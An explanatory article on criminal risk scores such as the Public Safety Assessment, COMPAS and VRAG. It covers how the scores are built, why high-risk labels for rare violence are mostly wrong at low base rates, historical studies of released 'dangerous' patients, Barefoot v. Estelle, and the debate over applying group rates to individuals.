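# Predicting Whether a Particular Person Will Commit a Crime, and Acting on the Prediction

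## What is a criminal risk score, and how is it made?

A criminal risk score is a number that estimates a person's chance of later being arrested, being convicted or missing a court date. It comes from a risk assessment tool, which applies a fixed rule to recorded facts about the person, such as age and past convictions. Researchers developed the rule from other people's records. Judges, parole boards, prison staff and police consult these scores when they decide whom to detain, release or watch.

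Suppose a judge must decide whether a 21-year-old charged with assault goes home until the trial or waits for it in jail. The report in front of the judge carries a high-risk label, which is the category a tool assigns when a score passes a chosen cut-off. With an invented figure of 30%, the judge could take that label to mean any of these things:

- Of past defendants with this score, 30% had a new arrest before their trial.
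- This defendant has a 30% chance of a new arrest.
- This defendant will commit a crime.

Anyone with the files can check the count of past defendants. Giving this defendant a personal chance of offending requires a further assumption, that the defendant resembles the people in the count in the ways that matter. Treating a forecast as a truth means going from the count to a flat prediction that this defendant will offend, with no probability attached. At a rate of 30%, that prediction would be false for about seven in ten such defendants, even if every arrest reflected a real crime and no crime went unnoticed.

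It is easy to read a risk score as one person's probability of missing court or being arrested, partly because officials describe the same tool in different ways. The Public Safety Assessment is a pretrial tool that Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use statewide. *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which trains courts to use the tool, says the score "estimates a person's likelihood" of appearing in court and staying free of arrest. Multnomah County in Oregon says in its own report that such tools do not provide "an actual probability of a single person's likelihood" of a missed date or an arrest. Both say the number comes from how other people with similar records behaved after release.

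### From parole tables to software

The method is about a century old. In 1923 the sociologist Hornell Hart proposed that parole boards score prisoners on many small facts at once and look up how earlier prisoners with the same score had done, as Schuessler (1955) recounts in *Parole Prediction*. In 1926 escaping prisoners in Illinois killed a deputy warden, and police who searched the office found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling parole. The governor appointed a commission to look into the parole system. Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, turned Hart's idea into a table as part of the commission's report, as Stevenson and Cox (2026) describe in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*. A parole board then used the table.

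Burgess's 1928 study, described in Vold's *Prediction Methods and Parole* (1931), covered 3,000 men on parole, 1,000 from each of three Illinois institutions. Burgess recorded 21 factors for each man, including his offence, criminal record, family, age, work history, punishments in prison and "social type", which had categories such as hobo, ne'er-do-well, farm boy and recent immigrant. For each category of a factor, he compared the men's rate of parole violation with the average for their institution. At Joliet prison, 28.4% of all the men violated parole, compared with 12.2% of those with a record of regular work and 44.4% of those with no work record. A man earned one point for every factor on which his category had a lower violation rate than average, so totals could run from 0 to 21.

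Joliet men with high totals violated parole far less often than those with low totals. Of the 68 with 16 points or more, one man (1.5%) violated parole, compared with 76% of the 25 with two to four points. Vold concluded that a particular inmate in the top group had 1.5 chances in 100 of violating parole, treating the group's rate as the individual's own chance. The Illinois board began using such tables in 1933. Burgess (1936) was more careful than Vold, writing in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* that it was still an open question whether a given inmate would fall among the 1.5% who violate or the 98.5% who do not. He wanted board members to use their own judgement on that.

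Other researchers soon tried to improve the scoring. Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck at Harvard dropped the weaker factors and gave the rest different weights. Schuessler reports that when Vold scored 1,192 Minnesota cases both ways, the two rankings nearly matched (a correlation of 0.92). Lloyd Ohlin later found that 12 factors worked as well as Burgess's 21. A bigger problem was that the tables went out of date. Among men released around 1940, violation rates were lower at every score than a 1938 Illinois table predicted.

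Point scales based on fixed facts spread through American criminal justice in the 1970s and 1980s. Later tools added things that can change, such as attitudes and treatment needs, and then tied the score to a plan for supervising the person, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *History of Risk Assessment*. More recently, developers have turned to machine learning, in which a program searches past cases for combinations of facts that go with the outcome, instead of adding up a short list of points. Hess and Turner note claims that these methods are more accurate and can capture complex interactions in the data.

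Stevenson and Cox argue that the early scales grew out of eugenic criminology, the belief that most crime comes from people with inborn defects. Burgess belonged to the American Eugenics Society, although he wrote mainly about the social causes of crime. This history leads Stevenson and Cox to ask what "high risk" is supposed to describe, though they do not think it discredits the tools. A 45% chance of rearrest might reflect someone's character, or poverty and difficult circumstances, and the sensible response may depend on which.

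Scores now turn up at most stages of a criminal case:

- **Bail.** Judges see them when deciding on release before trial.
- **Sentencing and parole.** McGarraugh (2013), in *Up or Out*, cites a 2008 survey in which 88% of American parole authorities used risk assessment, and a 2010 report of sentencing judges using it in at least ten states.
- **Civil commitment.** This is confinement outside the criminal sentence, usually of people with a mental disorder whom a court considers dangerous. Evaluators of sexual offenders often use Static-99, a ten-item scale on which six points or more counts as high risk.
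- **Policing.** Police forecasts can target places or individuals, as Kilis, Gundhus and Galis explain in *Prediction*. A forecast about a street corner attaches to nobody in particular, whereas a police list of persons does.

For violence alone, Douglas, Davies and colleagues, in *Algorithmic risk assessment tools in criminal justice*, count more than 200 available tools.

### Building a score

The developer first has to choose an outcome and a follow-up period, and this choice can affect the results more than everything done afterward. Vold gives two examples. Robert Gault collected official reports on 38,593 parolees in 18 states, found that 17.4% had violated parole, and concluded that about 80% became law-abiding. The Gluecks traced 510 men from a Massachusetts reformatory five to fifteen years later and concluded that 80% had gone on committing crimes. The studies followed different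 men, but Gault also counted reported violations during parole, while the Gluecks looked for crime over many years.

The Public Safety Assessment predicts whether a defendant will miss a court hearing, be arrested again, or be arrested for a new violent offense before trial. The philanthropy now called Arnold Ventures developed it from past cases. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research puts the total at about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions, but the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), an earlier formula sheet, put it at 1.5 million. Only cases in which a court released the defendant can supply these outcomes, because nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released.

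The researchers then kept the nine factors that best predicted the outcomes across jurisdictions. A review from Stanford Law School (2019) quotes their finding that facts from interviews did not improve the predictions, so staff score a person from adult records alone. The score also depends on the rules for reading those records. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), for example, three violent convictions from a single incident count as three.

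Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives the full point tables. Suppose the 21-year-old in front of the judge has another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date last year. The score for a new arrest works out like this:

| Factor | Possible points | This defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Age 22 or younger | 2 | 2 |
| Charge pending at time of arrest | 3 | 3 |
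| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 0 |
| Missed court dates in past two years | 1 for one, 2 for more | 1 |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **13** | **7** |

Seven points convert to a 5 on a scale from 1 to 6. A separate table for violence gives the defendant two points for the assault charge, one for the pending charge and one for the earlier conviction. The total of four is just enough to raise a "violence flag". If a prosecutor had dropped the pending charge a week before the arrest, the score for a new arrest would be 3 instead of 5 and there would be no flag, even though the defendant's own conduct would be the same.

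Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (2022) requires courts to report violence only as a flag that is present or absent, so the judge does not see how close the case was to the cutoff. It also forbids courts to merge the three results into one. The tool does not recommend detention or release. Each local court system writes its own matrix that matches scores to conditions of release, so what a 5 means for a defendant depends largely on local policy. In Pierce County, Washington, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research found that about 16% of people scored 5 or 6 for a new arrest.

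COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial tool. Northpointe, now called equivant, created it in 1998 to help plan rehabilitation, and courts later began using it in decisions about release and sentencing. New York, Wisconsin, California and Broward County, Florida, have used it. It has separate scales for misconduct before trial, for recidivism (reoffending, which researchers measure by a new arrest, conviction or imprisonment within a set period) and for violent recidivism. The violence scale is a weighted sum of the person's age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of breaking rules, and problems with work or education. Other parts of COMPAS use information about drug use, criminal associates and social surroundings. Anyone can recompute a Public Safety Assessment score by hand, but equivant treats its algorithms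 as trade secrets. That secrecy was at issue in Wisconsin's *Loomis* case, and a separate dispute concerns racial differences in the tool's errors.

### Measuring how well a score works

People who argue about these tools often quote different measures of the same performance. An invented example, in which a court releases all 100 defendants, shows how the measures relate.

| Label | People | New arrest | No new arrest | Share with new arrest |
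|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 30 | 15 | 15 | 50% |
| Medium risk | 30 | 6 | 24 | 20% |
| Low risk | 40 | 4 | 36 | 10% |
| **All** | **100** | **25** | **75** | **25%** |

The **base rate** is the share of the whole group that has the outcome, here 25%. The **positive predictive value** is the share of people with the high-risk label who go on to have the outcome, here 15 out of 30, or 50%. This measure is closest to the judge's question, because the judge knows the label but not yet the outcome.

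Two other measures start from the outcome. **Sensitivity** is the share of people with a new arrest who had been labelled high-risk, which is 15 out of 25, or 60%. The **false positive rate** is the share of people without a new arrest who had been labelled high-risk, which is 15 out of 75, or 20%. Dividing sensitivity by the false positive rate gives the **likelihood ratio**, here 3, which measures how strongly the label separates the two groups. Because 15 of the 30 people labelled high-risk had no new arrest, a critic can truthfully say that half of the high-risk labels were wrong, and a defender that the tool mislabelled only a fifth of the people who had no new arrest.

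These figures all depend on the cut-off. If the court also treated medium risk as high, the high-risk label would apply to 21 of the 25 people with a new arrest and 39 of the 75 without one. The positive predictive value would drop to 35%.

**Calibration** is agreement between the stated risk and what happens. If a tool's manual gives the high-risk group a 50% chance of a new arrest, the tool is well calibrated for that group if about half of its members are arrested again. Douglas and colleagues describe a tool that puts the figure above 80% when the true rate is 50%. Such a tool could still rank people correctly while overstating their risk.

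The **AUC** (area under the curve) measures only how well the scores sort people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person from the 25 with a new arrest has a higher score than a randomly chosen person from the 75 without one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The AUC for the table above is 0.73. By a common standard that Sacramento County Probation (2022) repeats, 0.71 or higher is "excellent", so this imaginary tool gets the top rating even though half of its high-risk labels are wrong. Real tools often sort less well. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson) found AUCs between 0.58 and 0.69 across 22,387 felony cases in New Mexico. Violence labels in particular are often wrong more than half the time.

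### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

All of these measures use the recorded outcome, usually an arrest or a conviction, as if it showed what the person did. Witmer (1927) pointed out early on, in *Some Factors in Success or Failure on Parole*, that such a study measures whether people avoid being caught. Vold made the same complaint about Burgess's table, which counted a man as a success if he broke the rules without anyone noticing.

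Police also sometimes arrest people who have done nothing, and they make more arrests where they patrol more, so two people who behave the same way can have different records. Using a stricter outcome, such as conviction, excludes some mistaken arrests but misses more real crimes. Even missed court dates can be undercounted. Joy (2023), in *Retrospective Study for the Use of the Arnold Public Safety Assessment*, found an official rate of 11% among Vermont felony defendants but thought the real rate was probably higher.

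In 2016 the Arnold Foundation wrote that the Public Safety Assessment predicts whether a defendant will "commit a new crime", and called this outcome "new criminal activity". By 2020 the name was "new criminal arrest", a category that includes a citation or summons, but the point values were identical. The newer name is the accurate one, though *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* still refers to new criminal activity.

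An arrest can also be for a minor offence. In Washington, DC, the Pretrial Services Agency (2026) reports that 12% of defendants awaiting trial in the community were arrested again in fiscal year 2025, 78% of them for misdemeanours. Among defendants originally charged with a violent or dangerous crime, 1.3%, or nine people, were arrested for another such crime. New assaults are far rarer than new arrests of any kind, so a judge who reads a score for "new criminal arrest" as the risk of another assault will overestimate that risk.

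## How often is a "high risk" label right?

Most high-risk labels for violence are wrong, mainly because the violence they predict is rare. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) reports that in most American jurisdictions, between 2% and 5% of released defendants are rearrested for a violent felony before trial. A label can therefore be wrong about most of the people who receive it, even if they are several times more dangerous than other defendants.

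To see why, let b be the base rate, s the sensitivity and q the false positive rate. Out of everyone the court releases, the tool correctly labels a share s × b and wrongly labels a share q × (1 − b). Dividing the correct labels by the wrong ones gives:

correct labels ÷ wrong labels = [b ÷ (1 − b)] × [s ÷ q]

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, written in terms of odds. The odds of the outcome before anyone sees the label are b ÷ (1 − b), and s ÷ q is the likelihood ratio. In the invented court with 100 defendants, the base rate was 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. The label had a likelihood ratio of 3, so the odds became 3 to 3 and the label was right half the time. If only 3% of defendants had the outcome, the odds would start at 3 to 97. The same label would raise them to 9 to 97, and it would be right about 8% of the time.

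Pollanen rearranges the formula to find out how informative a label has to be. For the positive predictive value to be at least a, the odds of a correct label must be at least a ÷ (1 − a), and so:

likelihood ratio ≥ [a ÷ (1 − a)] × [(1 − b) ÷ b]

The required likelihood ratio climbs steeply as the outcome gets rarer:

| Base rate | To be right 25% of the time | To be right 50% of the time | To be right 75% of the time |
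|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 5% | 6 | 19 | 57 |
| 3% | 11 | 32 | 97 |
| 2% | 16 | 49 | 147 |
| 1% | 33 | 99 | 297 |

At a 3% base rate, a "high risk" label needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time. Pollanen puts the ratios for published tools at about 2 to 6. In Washington, DC, 1.3% of defendants charged with a violent or dangerous crime were arrested for another one, so the label would need a ratio of about 76 to be right half the time.

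The bound follows from algebra, so it applies to a judge's hunch as much as to a computer program. The estimate of 2 to 6 is less certain. Pollanen calculates the ratio directly for one tool, COMPAS, using public records on 4,743 people in Broward County, Florida, and gets 4.3, with a margin of error from 3.1 to 5.8. For other tools, Pollanen mostly infers the ratio from the AUC, because validation studies rarely publish the figures needed to calculate it. Still, even a tool at the top of the range would need a ratio more than five times as high to reach 32.

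### Ten thousand defendants

In the Broward data, the COMPAS high-risk label for violence had a sensitivity of 39.6% and a false positive rate of 9.2%. Suppose a court releases 10,000 defendants, 3% of whom will be arrested for violence, and the label works as well as it did in Broward:

| | Violent arrest | No violent arrest | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk label | 119 | 892 | 1,011 |
| No high-risk label | 181 | 8,808 | 8,989 |
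| **All** | **300** | **9,700** | **10,000** |

The label is right for 119 people and wrong for 892, a positive predictive value of 12%. It also misses 181 of the 300 people who go on to have a violent arrest. If the court predicted that nobody would be violent, it would make 300 mistakes, compared with 1,073 for the tool. But that count treats wrongly labelling a harmless person as exactly as bad as missing a violent one, and few people would accept that. The label is still informative, because people who have it are nearly six times as likely to be arrested for violence as people who don't (12% compared with 2%).

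In Broward, the label was right 47% of the time. The base rate there was higher, at 17.3%, because the data used a broader definition of violent reoffending than a violent felony arrest before trial. The tool was no better at distinguishing people who would reoffend from those who wouldn't than in the example with 10,000 defendants. Quoting the 47% figure to a judge deciding on bail would therefore overstate the label's accuracy by a factor of about four.

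Predictions of any new arrest are right more often because that outcome is more common. Its base rate is usually 20% to 30%, and at those rates a label with a likelihood ratio of 4.3 would be right 52% to 65% of the time. A tool can therefore have a decent record on rearrest in general and a poor one on violence, even if it sorts people equally well on both.

High-risk labels are often wrong even when machine learning produces them. Mcgorrery and Gilmore (2016), in *Can we predict who will turn to crime?*, looked at forecasts by the statistician Richard Berk, some of which used up to 36 facts about each person. They put the accuracy of the high-risk forecasts at 31% for reoffending by people on bail for domestic violence, 9% for serious misconduct in prison, and 7% for homicide by people on parole or under supervision. They put the accuracy of the low-risk forecasts at 89%, 97% and 99%, respectively.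 The low-risk figures are less impressive than they look. Almost nobody under supervision commits a homicide, for example, so a prediction that a given person won't is nearly always right.

### Attempts to get past the bound

Recalibrating the scores could give the judge an accurate probability, with the manual listing labelled defendants' real 12% chance of violence instead of, say, 50%. But the same 1,011 people would still have the highest scores, and 892 of them would still commit no violence. Pollanen proves that rescaling the scores without changing people's order cannot change the likelihood ratio at the matching cut-off. Raising that ratio requires new information that separates the 119 who would commit violence from the 892 who would not.

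The AUC doesn't reflect any of this, because how well the scores sort people doesn't depend on how common the outcome is. Pollanen estimates that a tool with an AUC of 0.70 would have a positive predictive value of about 70% if half of all defendants had the outcome, 25% if a tenth did, and 10% if 3% did. A review of 19 tools found a median AUC of 0.68 for violence, and a validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Kentucky found AUCs of 0.64 to 0.66, all of which are decent by the usual standards.

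A stricter cut-off might make the label right more often, but it would miss more of the people who would be violent. The people with the very highest scores may well be violent more often than the labelled group as a whole, so a court could reserve the label for them. Suppose the label caught only 5% of the people who would be violent. To be right half the time at a 3% base rate, it could then apply to only about 30 of the 10,000 defendants, 15 of them correctly, and it would miss the other 285 violent cases. That might be a reasonable way to use a tool if the top scores really are that informative, but it would do very little to reduce violence, and courts don't use the labels that way now.

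A more serious objection is that the base rate may be too low because it comes only from people whom judges chose to release. If judges already detain the most dangerous people, violence would be more common among all defendants than among those released, and the label would be right more often. Pollanen checks this by doubling the base rate to 6%. The required likelihood ratio falls from 32 to about 16, still well above the published range, and the COMPAS label would be right about 22% of the time.

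For that label to be right half the time, the base rate would have to be about 19%. If a court releases 80% of defendants and 3% of those are later arrested for violence, the overall rate could reach 19% only if more than 80% of the detained defendants would also have been arrested for violence if released. That seems very unlikely. Pollanen also cites a study by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, who found that releasing marginal defendants, the ones judges disagree about, raised violent crime by about half a percentage point. This is weaker support than it first appears, because the worry is about defendants nearly every judge would detain.

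Pollanen also turns the positive predictive value into a "number needed to detain", the number of labelled people a court would have to hold to prevent one violent offence. It is 1 divided by the positive predictive value, or about 8.5 in the example. With a likelihood ratio of 4, it is 6 at a 5% base rate, 13 at 2% and 25 at 1%.

The number is right only if detention prevents the offence. Some detainees may assault someone in jail, or commit the crime after they get out, and if detention prevented only half of the offences, the court would need to hold 17 people for each offence prevented. Other errors make the number too high, because the calculation counts a person who would have committed three assaults only once and leaves out crimes that never lead to an arrest. Pollanen borrowed the idea from medicine, where doctors may have to give an effective treatment to between 3 and 100 patients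 for one to benefit. But most patients take a drug hoping to benefit themselves, whereas a detained defendant is held to protect other people.

### What happened when "dangerous" people got out

Courts have sometimes forced the release or transfer of people whom officials wanted to keep locked up as dangerous. These cases give some idea of what such people do when the state cannot act on its prediction.

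The best-known case began with Johnnie Baxstrom. New York kept him in an institution for the criminally insane after his maximum prison sentence ended, without a new hearing on whether he was still dangerous. In 1966 the US Supreme Court ruled that this denied him equal protection of the law. New York then had to move 967 patients from its maximum-security hospitals to ordinary mental hospitals. Steadman (2000) recalls in *From Dangerousness to Risk Assessment of Community Violence* that two psychiatrists had signed papers declaring each patient mentally ill and dangerous. The ordinary hospitals set up secure wards and gave their staff judo lessons.

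Monahan reports in *The Prediction of Violent Criminal Behavior* that 20% of the patients assaulted someone, in hospital or outside, during the next four years. Only 3% were dangerous enough to go back to a secure hospital. Researchers followed 121 of the patients into the community for an average of two and a half years. Nine were convicted of a crime, and only one of those convictions was for violence. Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza, who studied the transfers, concluded that the psychiatrists had been wrong about roughly four patients for every one they were right about.

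Something similar happened in Pennsylvania in 1971, after a federal court ruled in *Dixon* that the state had unconstitutionally committed patients to a maximum-security hospital. Thornberry and Jacoby, in *The Criminally Insane*, followed the 586 people the hospital had to let go, none of whom it officially considered cured. Within four years, 14% of the former patients had injured someone. Monahan's review, which counts 438 patients for this study, sets it beside several others from the same period:

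| People judged dangerous | Number | Years followed | Outcome | Rate among those judged dangerous | Rate among those judged safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baxstrom patients, New York | 967 | 4 | Assault | 20% | No such group |
| Dixon patients, Pennsylvania | 438 | 4 | Injuring someone | 14% | No such group |
| Offenders examined by Kozol's team | 49 | 5 | Serious assault | 35% | 8% |
| Patuxent patients, Maryland | 286 | 3 | Any new offence | 39% to 46% | 7% |
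| California parolees | 1,630 | 1 | Violent crime | 0.31% | 0.28% |
| New York defendants unfit for trial | 96 | 3 | Arrest for violence | 14% | 16% |

The famous Baxstrom and Dixon studies don't show whether the psychiatrists had any skill at predicting violence, because there was no comparison group of similar patients whom they had judged safe. Without one, we can't calculate a likelihood ratio. A label that is right 20% of the time could result from good judgement about a rare outcome or from picking patients at random.

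The studies with a comparison group had mixed results. Kozol's team had at least two psychiatrists, two psychologists and a social worker examine each offender separately. The people they judged dangerous were four times as likely to commit a serious assault as the people they judged safe, but the team was still wrong about two out of three of those it judged dangerous. In California, officials used case histories and psychiatric reports to sort more than 7,000 parolees, and the "potentially aggressive" group was hardly more violent than the rest. The likelihood ratio was about 1.1, and there were 326 wrong labels for each correct one. In the second New York study, defendants whom psychiatrists had called dangerous were slightly less likely to be arrested for violence than the other defendants.

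Age complicates the Baxstrom result, because most of the patients were middle-aged and people generally become less violent as they get older. The patients had spent an average of 14 years in secure hospitals, and some may have been dangerous when the state first locked them up. Age and criminal history did help to predict who would be arrested. Of 20 patients whom police later arrested, 17 were under 50 and had serious criminal records. But even among patients under 50 with serious records, at least two did nothing violent for each one who did. Monahan quotes the researchers' conclusion that anyone trying to make the fewest errors should have predicted that none of the patients would be dangerous.

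Supervision can also raise or lower the figures. Many of the Baxstrom patients stayed in hospital, where staff could prevent some assaults but also noticed others that would never have reached the police. At Patuxent, a Maryland institution that held offenders for treatment, the staff opposed the release of 286 patients whom the courts then freed. Of those released directly, 46% reoffended, compared with 39% of those conditionally released first. The 7% rate is for patients whom the staff recommended for release and who continued treatment while on parole. Some of the gap between 46% and 7% is therefore probably due to treatment and supervision rather than the staff's ability to predict.

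Later researchers predicted violence better, partly because they searched for it more thoroughly. In the MacArthur study, which Steadman helped run, researchers interviewed 939 psychiatric patients after discharge and also used records and reports from people who knew them. About 19% of the patients were violent within 20 weeks. The researchers found three high-risk groups in which an average of 45% were violent, and four low-risk groups that averaged 5%. The method left more than a quarter of the patients unclassified.

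This is an improvement on psychiatrists' unaided judgement in the 1960s. But going from 19% to 45% implies a likelihood ratio of only about 3.6, well within Pollanen's range, and at a 3% base rate the same label would be right about 10% of the time. Even that may be too high, because the researchers found the groups in the same data they used to measure the rates. Much of the apparent progress since Baxstrom comes from counting more of the violence that occurs.

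### *Barefoot v. Estelle* and the Texas predictions

Texas has asked juries to make this kind of prediction in capital cases since 1973. Before a jury can impose a death sentence, it must find that the defendant would probably commit "criminal acts of violence that would constitute a continuing threat to society". Marquart, Ekland-Olson and Sorensen (1989) explain in *Gazing into the Crystal Ball* that juries nearly always answer yes to the other questions on the form, so this one usually decides whether the defendant is sentenced to death.

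The U.S. Supreme Court case *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983) concerned expert testimony about whether a defendant would commit further violence. A Texas jury had convicted Thomas Barefoot of capital murder. He had four earlier convictions, two for drug offences and two for unlawful possession of firearms. Prosecutors called two psychiatrists, neither of whom had examined him, and asked them about a hypothetical man with his history. One of them, James Grigson, said there was a "one hundred percent and absolute" chance that this man would commit further violence, in prison or out of it. The jury deliberated for an hour and sentenced Barefoot to death.

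The American Psychiatric Association sent the Supreme Court a brief against this kind of testimony, giving as its best estimate that psychiatrists are wrong in two out of three predictions of long-term violence. The majority didn't dispute the figure, but noted that nobody claimed psychiatrists are always wrong, "only most of the time". It reasoned that if jurors may predict danger without help, it made little sense to stop them from hearing a psychiatrist, and that the defence could cross-examine the witness and call its own experts. It also worried that a ban would cast doubt on the predictions judges and parole boards make every day. Justice Blackmun, dissenting, thought this reasoning might be acceptable in a lawsuit about money but not when a person's life was at stake.

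The majority is right that courts often admit weak evidence and let the jury decide how much it is worth, but that only works if the jury can find out how weak it is. Barefoot's lawyer asked Grigson about the research on error rates, and Grigson replied that only a "small minority group" of psychiatrists accepted it. The defence called no expert to contradict him. Perlin (2024), in *Their Futures So Full of Dread*, calls *Barefoot* the most roundly criticised criminal procedure decision in modern history. Grigson testified in 167 capital cases, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Experts Say Texas Future Dangerousness Concept Is Based on Junk Science*.

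The "two out of three" figure probably understated the witnesses' error rate. According to the Court's own footnote, it came from research on institutionalized people with a history of violence and a diagnosis of mental illness, a group with a high base rate of violence. None of Barefoot's earlier convictions was for violence. The studies also didn't cover murderers serving life in prison, where Barefoot would have gone if the jury had spared him.

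Marquart and colleagues studied 92 Texas prisoners whom juries had judged a continuing threat but who later got off death row, mostly because the state commuted their sentences. They compared them with 107 people convicted of capital murder whose juries had not found them a continuing threat and who were sentenced to life. The two groups had similar pasts, with 18% of the first and 17% of the second having an earlier conviction for a violent crime.

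*Probability of Criminal Acts of Violence* (Reidy, Sorensen and Cunningham, 2013) reports that 5.5% of the prisoners predicted to be violent committed a serious assault in prison over an average of about six years, compared with 7.5% of those not predicted to be violent over about seven years. The juries' predictions were no better than chance, and on these numbers slightly worse. Two of the former death-row prisoners did kill again, one in prison and one after release, while none of the comparison group killed anyone in prison. This difference is the best evidence in the juries' favour, but two murders are too few to tell whether it was luck.

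Studies with longer follow-ups found much the same. Of 111 former death-row prisoners in Texas, followed for an average of 18 years, about 8% committed an assault that caused more than a minor injury, and none killed anyone. In Oregon, which copied the Texas question, Reidy and colleagues studied 115 men convicted of aggravated murder over an average of 15 years. Juries' predictions of violence were right 10% of the time, but 10% of the men for whom juries rejected that prediction were also violent. The predictions had a likelihood ratio of about 1, which means they didn't help distinguish the men who became violent from those who did not.

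These are rates for men in prison, where guards and locked doors prevent a lot of violence, and the same men might have been much more violent on the street. The Oregon men under sentence of death may have had especially few chances to hurt anyone, although that can't explain the Texas results for prisoners who had left death row. Reidy and colleagues argue that prison is the right setting to consider because a defendant who escapes the death penalty will normally be there. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals has told juries to ask whether the defendant would be a threat "whether in or out of prison", however long the sentence. Nobody can check the "out of prison" half of that prediction for someone who will never be released.

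## Does a group's rate apply to one member of it?

The Texas juries had to predict what one defendant would do, but researchers could test those predictions only by comparing rates of violence in groups. Courts that use risk scores go in the opposite direction, from a group's rate to a decision about one person. The reasoning usually runs like this:

- In past studies, 52% of the people in category Y of a certain test later committed violence.
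- Jones's score puts him in category Y.
- Therefore, Jones's risk of violence is similar to that of the people in category Y.

As with the defendant who scored 30%, the conclusion depends on Jones resembling the others in the ways that matter. The conclusion would follow with certainty if everyone in category Y had exactly the same chance of violence, but hardly anyone who builds or uses these tests believes that. The argument supports the conclusion as long as the court knows nothing else important about Jones.

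Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014), in *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*, call this the "group to individual" problem. Scientists nearly always study groups, while a trial court has to decide a single case. They therefore distinguish "framework" evidence, which describes a general pattern, from "diagnostic" evidence, which is an expert's opinion that the case in court is an instance of the pattern. Diagnostic evidence needs a sound framework, but a framework can be sound even if nobody knows how to apply it to one case.

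Psychologists know a lot, for example, about what makes eyewitnesses misidentify people, such as the presence of a weapon. Yet nearly all of them agree that this research can't show whether a particular witness is mistaken, or even how likely that is. A federal court in Alabama let an expert explain the research to the jury but not discuss the witnesses in the case. A North Carolina court, however, approved the exclusion of an expert who had not interviewed the witnesses or visited the crime scene. Faigman and colleagues found that courts rarely explain why they choose one approach over the other.

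In these terms, a count of what past offenders with Jones's score did is framework evidence. Calling the same figure Jones's own chance of violence makes it sound like diagnostic evidence, although it adds no information about him. Skeem and Monahan (2011), in *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment*, endorse a group-level definition of risk assessment, as estimating the likelihood of an outcome "occurring in a population".

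### A margin of error for one person

In 2007 the researchers Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke argued that risk scores are close to useless when a court applies them to an individual. They examined Static-99 and the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), which sorts offenders into nine categories. The VRAG data covered 618 people, 192 of whom were violent again during a follow-up of up to ten years.

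For each category, Hart and his colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true rate for 95% of the samples a researcher might draw. They used a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of people it is based on, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. In the fifth VRAG category, 41 of 116 people (35%) were violent again, and the formula gives an interval of 27% to 44%. With ten times as many people and the same rate, the interval would be about 33% to 38%.

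This is a standard use of the formula. To get a margin of error for one person, Hart and his colleagues then set n to 1 and left p at 35%. The interval widened to between 3% and 91%. They read this as meaning that they could be 95% certain that the person's own probability of violence lay somewhere in that range. The same step gives these results for other VRAG categories:

| Category | People | Violent again | Rate | Interval for the group | Interval with n = 1 |
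|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 | 0% | 0–26% | 0–79% |
| 4 | 111 | 19 | 17% | 11–25% | 1–86% |
| 5 | 116 | 41 | 35% | 27–44% | 3–91% |
| 7 | 74 | 41 | 55% | 44–66% | 7–96% |
| 8 | 29 | 22 | 76% | 58–88% | 12–99% |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 100% | 70–100% | 21–100% |

Nobody in the lowest category was violent again and everybody in the highest was, but even the "individual" intervals for these two categories overlap. Hart and his colleagues concluded that the results were "virtually meaningless" for individuals.

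They illustrated the idea with a card game in which the player loses if the dealer turns over a diamond and wins otherwise. Over 10,000 deals, the player can be 95% confident of winning between 74% and 76% of the time. For a single deal, they wrote, the chance of winning is still 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 99%.

### What was wrong with the calculation

In the card game, a player who knows that a quarter of the deck is diamonds knows that the chance of winning is exactly 75%, whether on one deal or on 10,000, as Mossman (2015) points out in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*. The player still doesn't know which card will come up. Hart and his colleagues mistook this uncertainty about the card for uncertainty about the chance of winning.

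The VRAG calculation has a similar problem. The 35% rate came from 116 people, and changing 116 to 1 throws out the other 115 while keeping a rate that only makes sense if they are included. Mossman and Sellke (2007) wrote in *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'* that the formulae "just don't mean anything" with 1 in place of n. They also asked what "individual risk" could refer to if a court knows only a person's category.

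Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, explain why the formula can't work this way. In a sample of one person, the reoffending rate can only be 0% or 100%, so it can't be 35%. Even with a rate of 0% or 100%, the formula is unreliable for such a small sample. Suppose someone's true risk is 20%. Wilson's 95% interval is 0% to 79% if that person doesn't reoffend and 21% to 100% if they do, and only the first range includes 20%. The interval therefore contains the true risk only 80% of the time.

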